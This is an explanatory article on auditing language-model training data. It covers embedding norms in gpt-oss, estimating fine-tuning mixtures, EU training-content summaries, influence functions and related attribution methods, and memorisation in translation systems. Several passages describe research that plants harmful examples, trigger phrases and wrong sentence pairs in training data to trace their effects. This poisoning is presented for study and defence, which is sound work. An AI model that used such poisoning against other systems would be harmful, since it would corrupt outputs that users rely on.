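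About 936 embeddings in gpt-oss have very low norms, around 2. Almost all belong to reserved tokens and certain single bytes. The likely explanation is weight decay, a common training method that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. If a token never occurs in the training text, nothing counteracts the shrinking. The tokens with norms above 200 are English words that are either very common or typical of reasoning and code, such as "accordingly" and "code". The non-English tokens with the highest norms include words in less widely used languages, such as Abkhaz, and many Chinese spam, gambling and adult-site phrases.

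A whole phrase becomes a single token only if it is frequent in the tokenizer's sample. The model itself may not have trained on the phrase, and asking it to translate the phrase gives some evidence of whether it did. The model receives a single number in place of the phrase's characters, so it has no obvious way to work out the meaning unless the token occurred in its training text.

In a September 2025 test, five OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models, had four attempts to translate each of about 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and name its language. GPT-5 was right every time for 18 tokens and wrong every time for 19. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

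A correct translation is fairly good evidence that the phrase was in the training data, because a lucky guess is unlikely. This test is a form of membership inference on a text only a few characters long. A wrong translation is weaker evidence that the phrase was absent, since it may have occurred too rarely for the model to learn it. Still, the 19 failures suggest that some phrases were common in the tokenizer's sample but rare or absent in the model's training data, and so that the two mixtures can differ even within one company.

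GitHub, a site where programmers share code, may be one source of the phrases. Phrases with more GitHub search results tended to get more correct answers in the test, with a Spearman correlation of 0.448 (1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated). GitHub holds some spam, as well as lists of phrases that websites use to block unwanted content. A model could have learned an adult-site phrase from such a list without training on any adult site. Phrases that are common on GitHub may also be common across the web, so the correlation does not show that OpenAI used GitHub.

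The norms are harder to interpret than the translations. The explanation based on weight decay assumes that OpenAI applied weight decay separately from the gradient steps, and that the embeddings are separate from the weights that score candidate tokens at the output. If the model used the same numbers for both, training would also change the embeddings of tokens that never occur, because the model would be learning not to produce them. Norms also depend on how often a token occurs and what the last stage of training was, among other things. Rare phrases with unusually high norms are hard to explain this way, since weight decay should have shrunk their norms. An auditor would need controlled training experiments before drawing conclusions from a norm alone. The translation test avoids most of these objections because it uses norms only to choose which tokens to try.

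### Estimating a fine-tuning mixture from weights

*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, July 2026) estimates each domain's percentage of the training data from the model's weights, but only for the data used in fine-tuning. The auditor needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, along with sample texts from each domain that the developer might have used. Suppose a company fine-tuned an open model on leaflets, news and subtitles. The difference between the two sets of weights shows the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model, and the gradient for a leaflet shows the direction in which training on that leaflet would move it. If the directions for leaflets roughly match the direction of fine-tuning, leaflets were probably a large part of the data.

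The gradients change as training proceeds, and developers rarely publish the weights from intermediate stages. WARP therefore creates 15 substitutes by blending the two published sets:

θ_t = (1 − a_t) θ_base + a_t θ_tuned

where a_t rises in even steps between 0 and 1. At each stage, every sample text gets the score

score = (−g · v) / |v|

where *g* is the gradient of the text's loss and *v* is the remaining distance to the fine-tuned weights, θ_tuned − θ_t. WARP rescales the scores at each stage and averages them by domain. It then converts the averages into shares, either with a fixed formula or with a small neural network. To train that network, the auditor has to fine-tune the base model many times on known mixtures.

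The researchers tested WARP on BERT and GPT-2 Small, two models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned each model on 40 different mixtures of each of four datasets. The "domains" were the datasets' own categories, such as four news topics or five levels of satisfaction in reviews. They measured mean absolute error, the average gap between the estimated and true share of a domain.

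| Method | BERT | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference on sample texts, totalled by domain | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP with the fixed formula | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP with the trained network | 0.046 | 0.104 |

At best, the estimates were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2 Small. Blended weights worked better than real intermediate weights, which gave errors of 7.4 and 12.1 points with the trained network. The researchers think this is because real training follows a more erratic path.

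WARP had a lower average error than membership inference, but for each model it did better on two datasets and worse on the other two. Its ten-point error for GPT-2 Small is also large when a typical domain makes up 10 to 33% of the data. With an error of that size, WARP might reveal that leaflets dominated the company's fine-tuning data, but it could not reliably distinguish a 20% share from a 30% share.

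The tests were also easier than a real audit. The network learned from models the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way and on the same sources as the models being tested, whereas an auditor would have to guess the developer's methods and sources. The researchers have yet to try WARP on models that go through several kinds of further training over dozens of domains, as modern language models do.

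### What developers declare

Auditors can compare such estimates with the provider's own summary of the content used to train the model. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish one, even if the model is open. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

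The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which doesn't require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets. For text, they choose one of three size ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle option covers a ten-thousandfold range. They describe the languages in words, without percentages. They also list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, up to the top 10% of domains, and say whether they used customers' data or text generated by other models.

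Parallel data could easily go unnamed, because providers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type that they used. For smaller datasets, a general description is enough. If a developer trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, a parallel corpus would need more than 300 billion tokens to require naming. The 10.1 million sentence pairs in Alice's translation system probably contain fewer than 1 billion tokens. A dedicated translation system may not need a summary at all, because a model that only translates is probably not general-purpose.

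Many providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026. Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. In August, the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the summary template asks for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, but not which version, so an auditor could not look up which pages were in it.

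The AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, with 46 models apparently still lacking one. The lab grades summaries from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Apertus, an open Swiss model, received A and A+, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+. The grades reflect how well a summary meets the requirements, and the graders cannot check most of the claims against the corpus. The lab found no summary for gpt-oss. OpenAI's description of those models mentions trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, which is too vague for the token test to confirm or contradict.

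The summaries and the tokenizer estimates overlap most in the languages they cover, which is also where the estimates are most accurate. If a summary listed only English and French, but the merges implied that 8% of the tokenizer's sample was German, the auditor would have good grounds to ask the developer why. The developer might have left German out of the summary or copied the tokenizer from another company.

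## How can an output be traced to the training examples behind it?

Suppose the translation company gives its training corpus to the hospital's auditor, who finds forty leaflets containing "lowered the dose to 20 mg". The auditor still has to find out whether the system would have made its mistake without them. The most direct test is to remove the leaflets, retrain the system and translate the note again. But each suspected text or group of texts needs its own retraining, and with a large model most auditors could not afford even one. Training data attribution methods try to estimate what would happen without retraining the system.

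### Deriving the influence function

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The method works out how the trained model would change if a training example were given slightly more weight, rather than removed.

Let θ stand for the model's weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on an example *z*, and *N* for the number of examples. Training looks for the weights θ* with the lowest average loss. If example *k* receives extra weight ε, the quantity to minimise becomes

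(1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z_k, θ)

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new best weights θ(ε) satisfy

(1/N) Σ ∇L(z_i, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z_k, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z_k, θ*) = 0

*H* is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Rearranging gives the change in the weights:

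dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z_k, θ*)

The auditor wants to explain an output, so the last step goes from the weights to a query *q*, such as the German sentence followed by the translation with "to 20 mg". By the chain rule, the loss on the query changes at the rate

influence of k on q = −∇L(q, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_k, θ*)

If the value for a leaflet is negative, giving the leaflet more weight would lower the loss on the query and so make the mistranslation more likely. To predict the effect of removing the leaflet, the auditor multiplies the value by −1/N, because each example starts with a weight of 1/N in the average.

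The H⁻¹ term accounts for how much the rest of the corpus limits the leaflet's effect on the weights. Without it, the formula would only measure whether training on the leaflet pushes the weights in a direction that makes the query more likely. Where the average loss curves steeply, even a small move makes the model much worse on other examples, so one leaflet can barely shift the weights. The same push moves them further where the loss is nearly flat.

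### A worked example with three numbers

A simple example is a model with one weight, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss for a number *x* is (θ − x)²/2, the best θ is the mean, 3. The gradient for the number 6 is then 3 − 6 = −3 and the second derivative is 1, so dθ/dε = 3. Removing the 6 means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ will change by −1, from 3 to 2. The actual new value is 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2.

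The error comes from treating a curve as a straight line. The exact solution, θ(ε) = (3 + 6ε)/(1 + ε), has a slope of 3 at ε = 0 but gets steeper as ε falls. Reducing the weight on the 6 also reduces the total weight, so each further reduction moves the mean more.

When one number is removed from a set of *N*, the predicted change in the mean is (N − 1)/N of the true change, which is two-thirds for three numbers and 99.9% for a thousand. The error grows with the share of the data removed. If a block of identical numbers makes up half the data, the formula predicts only half the effect of removing it. The error would therefore be small for one leaflet among millions, but could be large for a large group of similar texts.

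A more serious problem for neural networks is that the derivation assumes training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely train language models that far, and that the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. *H* may then have no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to each entry on the diagonal of *H*. This is equivalent to penalising movement away from the current weights, so the result describes a model kept close to those weights, which may differ from one retrained freely without the leaflet.

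### Making the calculation feasible

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights would have a Hessian with a billion billion entries. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

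They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small tables, one for the activations entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full Hessian would have 256 trillion entries, while the two tables have 32 million in total. Inverting the two tables is enough to invert the layer's approximate curvature. A further pass over the training data corrects the estimated curvature in each direction. The researchers reported that EK-FAC was about as accurate as methods that need much more computation.

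TracIn, a method from 2020, avoids the Hessian altogether. A simple training step on an example *z* moves the weights by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. That changes the loss on the query by about −η∇L(q)·∇L(z). TracIn adds up these effects over checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ η_t ∇L(q, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t)

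A high sum means that training on the leaflet made the query more likely at the time. The leaflet may still have been unnecessary, since later leaflets might have taught the system the same thing. If the auditor has only the final weights, the sum becomes a single comparison of gradients, much like the one WARP makes between sample texts and a fine-tuned model.

Another approach is to retrain the model on many random subsets of the corpus and record each retrained model's loss on the query. The researcher then fits a linear equation that predicts a model's loss based on which texts were in its subset, and the coefficient for each text is its estimated influence. This usually takes too much compute for an audit of a large model, but researchers use it to check methods that need less.

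### Comparing predictions with retraining

The standard check is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. The researcher draws *K* random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records the resulting losses on a query, y_1 to y_K. The attribution method supplies an influence w_i for every training example, and its prediction for a subset A_k is the sum

ŷ_k = Σ w_i, over the examples i in A_k

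The LDS is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual values, averaged over many queries, so a perfect ranking of the subsets scores 1.

The LDS uses only ranks, so it ignores errors in the size of predicted changes. For the numbers 1, 2 and 6, the influence function predicts that removing each one would change their mean by +0.67, +0.33 and −1. The true changes are +1, +0.5 and −1.5. Every prediction is a third too small, but the ranking is correct. A method with a high LDS could help an auditor decide which leaflets to investigate, but might not predict whether removing them would be enough to change the translation.

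In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) used the LDS to test a method that works with activations instead of gradients. STRIDE keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a small adjustment to the model's next-token scores for each of many overlapping subsets of the corpus. The adjustment has to improve predictions on the texts in the subset while changing predictions on other texts as little as possible, so it imitates the effect of training on that subset.

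To explain the hospital's sentence, STRIDE would apply each adjustment in turn and record how much the loss changed. If the loss fell mainly for subsets that contained a certain leaflet, that leaflet would get a high score. Formally, STRIDE finds the influences *w* that minimise

½ |y − Mw|² + λ Σ |w_i|

where *y* holds the recorded changes and *M* shows which texts belong to which subsets. The λ term pushes most influences to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few texts matter for any one output. In the pretraining tests, typically about 55 texts per query kept a score above zero.

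That assumption might hold for "to 20 mg" if the system learned the phrase from a few leaflets. It fits the wrong pronoun less well, because the system may have learned to write "he" after "doctor" from many thousands of sentences. STRIDE would still return a short list in that case.

Dagli and colleagues tested four models trained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens, using 500 queries and 256 subsets that each kept about 30% of the data.

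| Method | Basis of the score | 286M weights | 537M | 897M | 1.38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared words, especially rare ones | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 |
| GTE | Similar meaning, judged by a separate model | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 |
| LoGRA | Compressed gradients with curvature | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| AirRep | Text representations trained for attribution | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | Not feasible |
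| STRIDE | Simulated training on subsets | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 |

STRIDE did best at every size and took about 10 hours on the largest model, compared with an estimated 52 for LoGRA. But all the scores were low, and they varied widely between queries. STRIDE's standard deviation on the largest model was 0.131, so for some queries the ranking must have been close to useless. The scores are probably low partly because of chance differences between training runs. Two models trained on the same subset with different random seeds would have slightly different losses, so even a perfect method would score below 1.

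STRIDE may also have an advantage on this measure because part of its training encourages the effects of different texts to add up, as the LDS assumes they do. Without that part, its score on the smallest model fell from 0.158 to 0.096.

Another test gave little support for STRIDE's rankings. Dagli and colleagues trained the model for one step on the 10, 20 or 50 highest-ranked texts for a query and compared the effect with a step on random texts. The differences in log-probability per token were tiny, between −0.0125 and +0.0055. The researchers count negative values as success, but by the formula they give, a negative value means that the top-ranked texts helped less than random ones.

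They also tried to find test questions leaked into fine-tuning data. They inserted copies of mathematics problems into a small model's training data, then checked whether each method gave the copies extreme scores. LoGRA found 62% of them, and adding STRIDE raised this to 74%. However, LoGRA's extreme scores included large negative ones. In one of the models, 12 of the 45 leaked problems had copies near the bottom of the ranking, as though training on a problem had made the model worse at it. AirRep found 92%, but it did about equally well whether or not the model had memorised the problem, because it was detecting identical text, which an ordinary search could also do.

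### Do the top-ranked examples have the right content?

An auditor usually reads the top of a ranking, so it matters whether the top-ranked texts look like plausible causes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested this on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral with about 7 billion weights each. They compared three gradient methods, two of which used the Hessian, with RepSim, which looks for training examples whose activations resemble the query's.

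One experiment fine-tuned the models on 20 harmful examples mixed with varying amounts of harmless data. When a model then answered a harmful request, a method was right if it ranked one of the 20 first. In other experiments, the right answer was an example from the same category as the query, or one with the same trigger phrase. The table shows how often each method's top choice was right, across both models.

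| What the top-ranked example should have been | Gradient methods | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, where 50% of the data was | 82.5–95% | 97.5–100% |
| Harmful, where 25% of the data was | 7.5–52.5% | 97.5–98.3% |
| Harmful, where 8% of the data was | 0.1–21.2% | 96–97.7% |
| The same emotion, out of five | 26.7–43.8% | 88.5–92.2% |
| The same grammar exercise, out of ten | 14–54.1% | 100% |
| The same kind of arithmetic, out of ten | 94–99% | 100% |
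| The same trigger phrase, out of five | 16.3–42.6% | 95.7–100% |

When 8% of the training data was harmful, a random choice would pick a harmful example 8% of the time. On Llama 2, all the gradient methods did worse than that. For one request about insider trading, they ranked an explanation of linear regression or advice on recycling paper first, while RepSim ranked instructions for identity theft first.

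Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. They also argue that a change in the weights does not necessarily produce a matching change in behaviour, which would be a problem even with an exact Hessian.

The results on harmful data are strong evidence because the harmful examples, as a group, did cause the behaviour. Llama 2 complied with 0.5% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with 90% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful data. The other tests are weaker evidence because they rely on the assumption that the most influential examples belong to the same category as the query, which nobody checked by removing those examples. The assumption could be wrong, since a model may learn to recognise sadness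 partly from examples of anger. These tests also favour RepSim because they reward resemblance, which is what RepSim measures.

Sindlinger and colleagues removed the suspected causes of an output from the training data before testing the methods. In one case, they filtered out the sentences they could identify as teaching the model to write "the boy hurt himself" rather than "the boy hurt herself". They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one, then kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these, the removed sentences had very probably taught the first model the rule. The researchers could then count how many of the ten sentences a method ranked as most influential came from the removed set.

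They did this for four rules of English grammar and for facts such as the capital of Poland, using GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To focus on the rule itself, they ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version than the incorrect one:

contrast = support for "the boy hurt himself" − support for "the boy hurt herself"

At best, 86% of the top ten sentences had the relevant property for phrases such as "there are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for the word order of certain questions and for words like "anymore", which need a negative. It was 30% for pronouns like "himself" and at most 35% for facts. K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, was the most consistent of the three approximations tested, and plain gradient comparison was the worst.

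Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain "himself", but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For facts, 66% of the top sentences in the Wikipedia model named only one of the two things involved, such as Paris but not France, and 19% named both. Some were fragments, such as a city and a date, which probably ranked highly because of how the researchers adjusted for length.

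The filtering experiment suggests why facts are hard to trace. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that contained both names, yet more than half of the facts the models had learned remained. A model can sometimes guess a fact from texts that never state it. Similarly, the hospital's system might have written "to 20 mg" without being trained on a leaflet containing those words. The study used only one training run for each amount of data, so some of its percentages may be due to chance.

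The contrast could be useful for translation, where auditors often know which word is wrong. The hospital's auditor could compare a text's influence on "before he went home" with its influence on "before she went home". Texts that only mention doctors and doses should affect both versions about equally, so they would drop out of the ranking. Concept Influence, another recent method, replaces the loss on a particular sentence with a measure of a concept.

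### Why word-overlap search sometimes does better

BM25, a standard search method, scores a text by how many of the query's words it contains, giving more weight to rare words. BM25 does not use the model, but in Sindlinger and colleagues' test on "himself", all of its top ten sentences came from the removed set.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why gradient-based methods can miss training documents that a word search finds. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents the model had learned each fact from. They then varied the number of documents per fact and tested whether each method could find them all.

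TRAK, which uses compressed gradients, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one, but less than 10% when each fact had 50. EK-FAC found 70% and 45%, respectively. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced the share TRAK found almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a distinctive name.

One reason for the failures is that standard methods average over every token in a document. If only the tokens "20 mg" in a 500-token leaflet contributed to the error, the other 498 or so would mostly add noise. Another reason lies in the loss. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to a token in the training document. Yu and colleagues compare the usual loss, −log p, with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

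gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

Suppose the model has learned the leaflet so well that it gives "20" a probability of 0.99. The factor is then 0.01, so the token that matters most contributes almost nothing to the leaflet's gradient. A hard-to-predict drug name with a probability of 0.1 has a factor of 0.9. As a result, a text can look unimportant because the model learned it well.

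Replacing the usual loss with the negative log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document improved six tracing methods by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points across the tests. In the case examined most closely, a simple gradient method found 1% of the right documents with neither change, 30% when counting only the top tokens, 35% with the new loss, and 100% with both.

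They also tested the changes on FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of facts and documents, by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining, which gives the kind of evidence an auditor needs most. When they removed the largest number of documents, the model's accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with standard TRAK and by 40% with TRAK using the new loss. With both changes, the drop for EK-FAC grew from 30% to 46%. Choosing only the top tokens made little difference here, so the best number of tokens to keep probably depends on the data, and a real auditor has no answer key for choosing it. All the tests used single-token answers.

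RepSim, which was nearly perfect in Li and colleagues' experiments, did poorly on the invented facts. Harmful requests resemble one another, whereas Yu and colleagues deliberately phrased their questions differently from the documents. Methods based on resemblance work when the cause of an output looks like the query, but the auditor can't know in advance whether it does. For the hospital, a word search is a sensible way to look for the source of "20 mg", but it would be less useful for the pronoun because thousands of sentences contain both "doctor" and "he".

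### Errors that build up during training

TracIn and related methods avoid the assumption that training has converged, but they have other sources of error. Suppose the model trains on example *z* at step *s* and finishes at step *T*. A fuller version of the calculation estimates how the final loss on the query would change if the model had skipped *z* at that step:

change ≈ η_s ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ [ Π (I − η_t H_t) ] ∇L(z, θ_s)

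The product runs over all the later steps. Each factor describes how one of those steps shrinks or redirects the trace left by *z*.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with the results of repeating training without the example at that step. The formula assumes that each step follows only the current gradient, but developers train almost all modern models with AdamW, which also uses running averages of earlier gradients. Skipping an example therefore also changes these averages, which in turn changes every later step.

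The researchers derived a version of the formula for AdamW. For GPT-2, this version raised the Spearman correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried, and from 0.48 to 0.84 at the lowest. For a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the correlation rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

Most of the remaining error came from treating each step as a straight line, the same simplification that gave 2 instead of 1.5 for the mean. Higher learning rates increased the error because they made each step longer. The error also accumulated, so estimates were least accurate for examples the model had seen early in training. This suggests that auditors can trust attribution more for a short final round of fine-tuning than for pretraining. The largest model in the study had only 1 billion weights, so the size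 of the errors in larger models is uncertain.

The auditor would also need the checkpoints, the learning rates and a record of which examples the model saw at each step. Published weights and data are not enough to reconstruct these.

### Is removing one example the right test?

Defenders of influence functions can argue that removing one example and retraining is the wrong test. Removing one leaflet from millions has such a small effect that random differences between training runs may hide it. The test also misses the joint effect of a group, such as five hundred near-identical leaflets. Damping also makes the formula unlikely to match unconstrained retraining exactly.

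This is a fair defence against tests that remove single examples. But it doesn't explain the low LDS values, which come from removing large groups of texts, or the failure to find harmful examples that had clearly changed the model as a group. And because a score that need not match any experiment can't be shown to be wrong, this defence makes it more important to state what an influence score is supposed to predict.

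*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a text, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture. Evidence about the effect of one of these changes does not establish the effect of another. A text that taught the model something early in training may be of little use later, so a developer filtering data for a new translation system should not simply keep whatever influenced the old one.

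Matlin and colleagues discuss a study in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to look for the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless texts. When the researchers scored individual tokens instead and suppressed about 2% of them during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency. Matlin and colleagues note that the study does not show whether the approach would work on a different corpus.

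The hospital's auditor could run a similar experiment on a smaller scale if the leaflets were in the fine-tuning data. The auditor would remove all forty and repeat the fine-tuning several times with different random seeds, then do the same with those leaflets restored and forty unrelated ones removed. If "to 20 mg" disappeared only when the suspected leaflets were missing, that would be good evidence that they had caused the error, whichever method had found them.

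## Which training examples cause a translation system's errors?

Attribution methods start from one output and look for its causes in the corpus. Researchers have also planted faults in parallel data and recorded which errors follow. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, added 21,000 wrong sentence pairs to a German–English corpus of 160,000 pairs. They did this in four ways and trained a small translation system on each version. They had each system translate the same 21 German sentences and checked the results by hand.

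| Wrong pairs added to the corpus | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| Different German sentences, each with a different unrelated English one | 7 hallucinations |
| Different German sentences, sharing 21 English ones that recur 1,000 times each | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training target |
| 21 German sentences, each recurring 1,000 times with a different English one | 16 outputs that repeat a phrase over and over |
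| 21 fixed pairs, each recurring 1,000 times | The wrong training target every time |
| None | No hallucinations |

In the third and fourth versions, the test sentences were the recurring German sentences. The first two systems' training data did not include the test sentences, so the wrong pairs had damaged translations of new sentences. In the second version, a sentence about an unpleasant situation was translated as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". Twenty-one sentences are too few to distinguish 7 hallucinations from 9, but the repeated phrases clearly came from the third pattern. The English–German systems showed similar but mostly weaker effects, with 3, 2 and 10 failures for the first three patterns.

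An auditor could use these results to decide which training examples to check. If a system outputs a fluent sentence unrelated to its input, the auditor can check whether the corpus pairs that sentence with many different sources. If the output keeps repeating itself, the auditor can look for a source with many conflicting translations. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed these problems, because BLEU was between 33.3 and 34.0 for all the noisy systems and 33.7 for the clean one.

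The hospital's error fits neither pattern well. Most of the sentence is correct, and only the dose and the pronoun are wrong.

### Counterfactual memorisation

Wrong pairs are not the only suspects. A system can also memorise a correct pair without learning much that it can apply to other sentences. Counterfactual memorisation measures this for a source sentence *x* and its training target *y*:

CM(x, y) = p(y | x) after training on the pair − p(y | x) after training without it

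Suppose a system gives the target a probability of 0.9 when it has trained on the pair and 0.1 when it has not. The score is 0.8, so the translation depends almost entirely on that one pair. If the second probability were 0.85, the score would be only 0.05, because the system would have learned nearly as much from the rest of the corpus. Forty identical leaflets would each score close to zero, because the system could learn the same translation from the other 39.

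Raunak and colleagues estimated a version of this score that uses the overlap between a system's translation and the training target instead of the probability. They trained ten systems on random subsets of the corpus and, for each pair, compared the systems trained on it with the rest. They then tried adding different common words to the start of the German sentences in the 100 most memorised pairs and 100 random others. For 51 of the memorised sentences, but only one of the random ones, at least one added word produced a translation that had almost nothing in common with the original.

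The result depends on how finely the researchers measured memorisation. With exact matches instead of partial overlap, the counts were 8 and 4. The memorised sentences were also unusual, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", which the corpus translates as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether memorisation makes a sentence fragile or whether unusual sentences are both fragile and hard to learn except by memorising them.

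### Which pairs a system memorises

In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) computed the probability-based score for a million sentence pairs in each of five directions, from English into German, Dutch, French, Spanish and Italian. They trained 40 systems, each on a random half of the data, instead of retraining without each pair in turn. About 20 systems had therefore seen any given pair and about 20 had not, and the score is the difference between the two groups' average probabilities. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that length alone would not lower a sentence's score. Scores computed from the first 20 systems and from the last 20 had a correlation of 0.94.

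Their map places each pair according to its two probabilities. Four of their English–Dutch examples show why both are useful:

| What the Dutch training target does | Probability after training on it | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates word for word | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Leaves out "had our little adventure" | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Adds a word meaning "likewise" | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
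| Says "life" instead of "lie" | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Pairs with rare words, long sentences or words split into many tokens tended to have high scores. Badly mismatched pairs did not, because the systems failed to learn them even after 100 passes through the data. The researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and found that the systems more easily memorised targets that omit something than targets that add something. If the same holds for the hospital's system, a single leaflet whose English half adds a dose missing from the German is an unlikely cause of "to 20 mg", and a group of similar leaflets is more plausible.

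Deleting every memorised pair would be a mistake. Dankers and colleagues removed groups of pairs from different parts of the English–Dutch map and retrained the system each time. Removing pairs with high memorisation scores generally did the most damage to translation quality and made the system more likely to hallucinate when a word was inserted into the source sentence. Yet the training sentences on which a system hallucinated also tended to have high scores. A memorised pair can therefore improve a system's translations of other sentences even though the system is prone to hallucinate on that pair's own source sentence.

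The researchers also showed that an auditor might not need 40 systems. A small neural network using only surface features, such as word frequency and length, predicted the scores with a correlation of about 0.7. They used its predictions to choose training data from 30 million new pairs. The resulting systems hallucinated less than systems trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data. All five target languages have plenty of data, so it is unclear how well the method would work for languages with little.

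### Errors inherited from a teacher

Many companies train a small, fast translation system, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher translates the source half of a parallel corpus, and the student trains on those translations. The student can learn the teacher's faults as well as its skill. When Raunak and colleagues translated their original corpus with a system trained on it, an automatic check for hallucinations flagged 120 pairs, compared with 41 in the original. When they used a teacher that had trained on the recurring English sentences, the check flagged 688.

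Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, studied student models in five translation directions, using 12 to 48 million sentence pairs. They compared each student with a baseline of the same size trained on the original human translations. The students translated better than the baselines, but they also reproduced 3.4% more of those human translations exactly, even though they had never trained on them directly.

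The gap was much larger for extractive memorisation, in which a system produces the whole target after seeing at most three-quarters of the source. For example, a student given only the Polish for "the Trinidad and Tobago team" added that it was the national football team. The students' rate was on average 57% higher than the baselines'. This is surprising because the teachers had reproduced only about 18% of the original targets, so the students had seen far fewer of them than the baselines had.

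Some of the memorised text came from the teacher's translations. One student, given the words "Electrical industry in Dominican", completed the country's name in German and added the website name "AmarillasLatinas.net". Like "to 20 mg", this addition fits the context but has no support in the input. If the hospital's system was a student, the auditor might find the dose in the teacher's translations and still need the teacher's own corpus to discover where it came from.

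Students also produced 31% more translations with endlessly repeated phrases than the baselines did, though the increase varied widely and did not occur for Polish–English. Such failures are rare, making up 0.021% of the student's English–German translations and 0.014% of the baseline's. But on badly matched training pairs, the students produced better translations than the teachers or the baselines, according to an automatic quality estimate. Dankers and Raunak suggest that the teacher had already filtered out some of the noise.

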